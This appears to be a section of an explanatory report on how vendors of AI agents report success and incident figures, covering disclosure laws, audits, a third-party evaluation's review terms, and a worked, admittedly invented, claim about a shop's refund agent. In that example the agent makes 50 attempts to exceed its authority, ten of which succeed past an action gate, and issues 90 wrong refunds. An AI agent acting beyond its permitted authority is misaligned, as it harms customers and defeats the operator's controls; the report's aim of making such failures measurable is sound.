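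A company that announces "no reportable incidents" may therefore have had no problems, had many below the reporting threshold, or not looked for any. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents every year from January 2027, and New York's new office must do the same from January 2028. Neither law requires these summaries to state how much the models were used, so readers may get incident counts that they can't convert into rates.

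### Reporting standards and audits

The European Commission has begun to standardise incident reports. In September 2025 it published draft guidance and a reporting template, which should align with the OECD's common reporting framework, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. The template could make incidents easier to compare between companies, but it doesn't define a resolution, a failed call or a correct block.

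According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive serious-incident reports. Codex appears to be one of these systems, since OpenAI builds it on its own models. The refund agent would not be one if the shop used another company's model.

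The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill Senator Gounardes introduced in May, would require large frontier developers to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk contradicted the findings. The check would not cover a vendor's claim that its agent resolves 73% of conversations.

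The bill's conditions for verifiers would still suit a voluntary audit of such a claim. The developer couldn't make payment depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial stake in the other. The auditor would see unredacted documents and publish a summary within 60 days. For the refund agent, the auditor would also need the raw traces and the dated definitions to reproduce each count and draw its own sample of flagged and unflagged cases.

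OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

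### A claim written out in full

The following claim uses the example log. The dates, the conditions and the figures for May are additional inventions.

> In June 2026, customers opened 10,000 conversations with the shop's refund agent, which answered 9,000. Percentages are of answered conversations unless stated otherwise. The agent solved an estimated 63% (95% interval 61% to 66%). Customers confirmed a solution in 33%, and counting every customer who left silently as a success would raise the rate to 73%. The estimate counts three quarters of the silent customers as successes, based on an auditor's check of a random 200. It assumes that every confirmation was genuine and that no conversation with a handover or complaint was a success. Of 100,000 tool calls, 5% failed, and 0.5% were failures that retries did not fix. An audit of all refunds also found 90 wrong ones. In total, 4.3% of conversations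 had an unresolved failure or a wrong refund. The gate checked 8,000 actions and blocked 240. An auditor reviewed all 8,000 and found 50 attempts to exceed the agent's authority, of which the gate stopped 40 and 10 succeeded. Nobody reviewed the 92,000 calls that do not pass through the gate. Monitoring flagged 450 conversations, and staff confirmed harm to five customers. This is a minimum, because monitoring missed at least 40 of the wrong refunds. The shop last searched the logs on 31 August. The agent used the same model version, tools and instructions all month. It could refund goods but not delivery charges, and it passed customers to staff on request. The shop settled the definitions used here on 20 May. Its earlier error rate left out wrong refunds, so the 3.5% it published for May becomes 4.6% under the new definition.

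A real operator would also name the model version and link to the definitions. Few customers will read all of this, so the shop needs a headline. "Our agent solved about 63% of the conversations it answered in June, and customers confirmed 33%" is short enough for an advertisement and gives readers roughly the right impression.

### Questions about a headline figure

A reader who has only the headline figure can ask the company for the missing details. Without answers to the first three questions, the reader can't compare the figure with any other.

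- What exactly did the company count, and how did it treat silence, retries and partial success?
- What did it divide by, and which cases did it leave out?
- Who or what decided that an event had occurred, and did anyone check the cases that the detector didn't flag?
- How many events and how many cases are behind the percentage?
- Which dates and model version does the figure cover, and has the definition changed since the previous one?
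- What was the agent allowed to do, and who or what could stop it?
- If the company reports no incidents, what would have counted as one?
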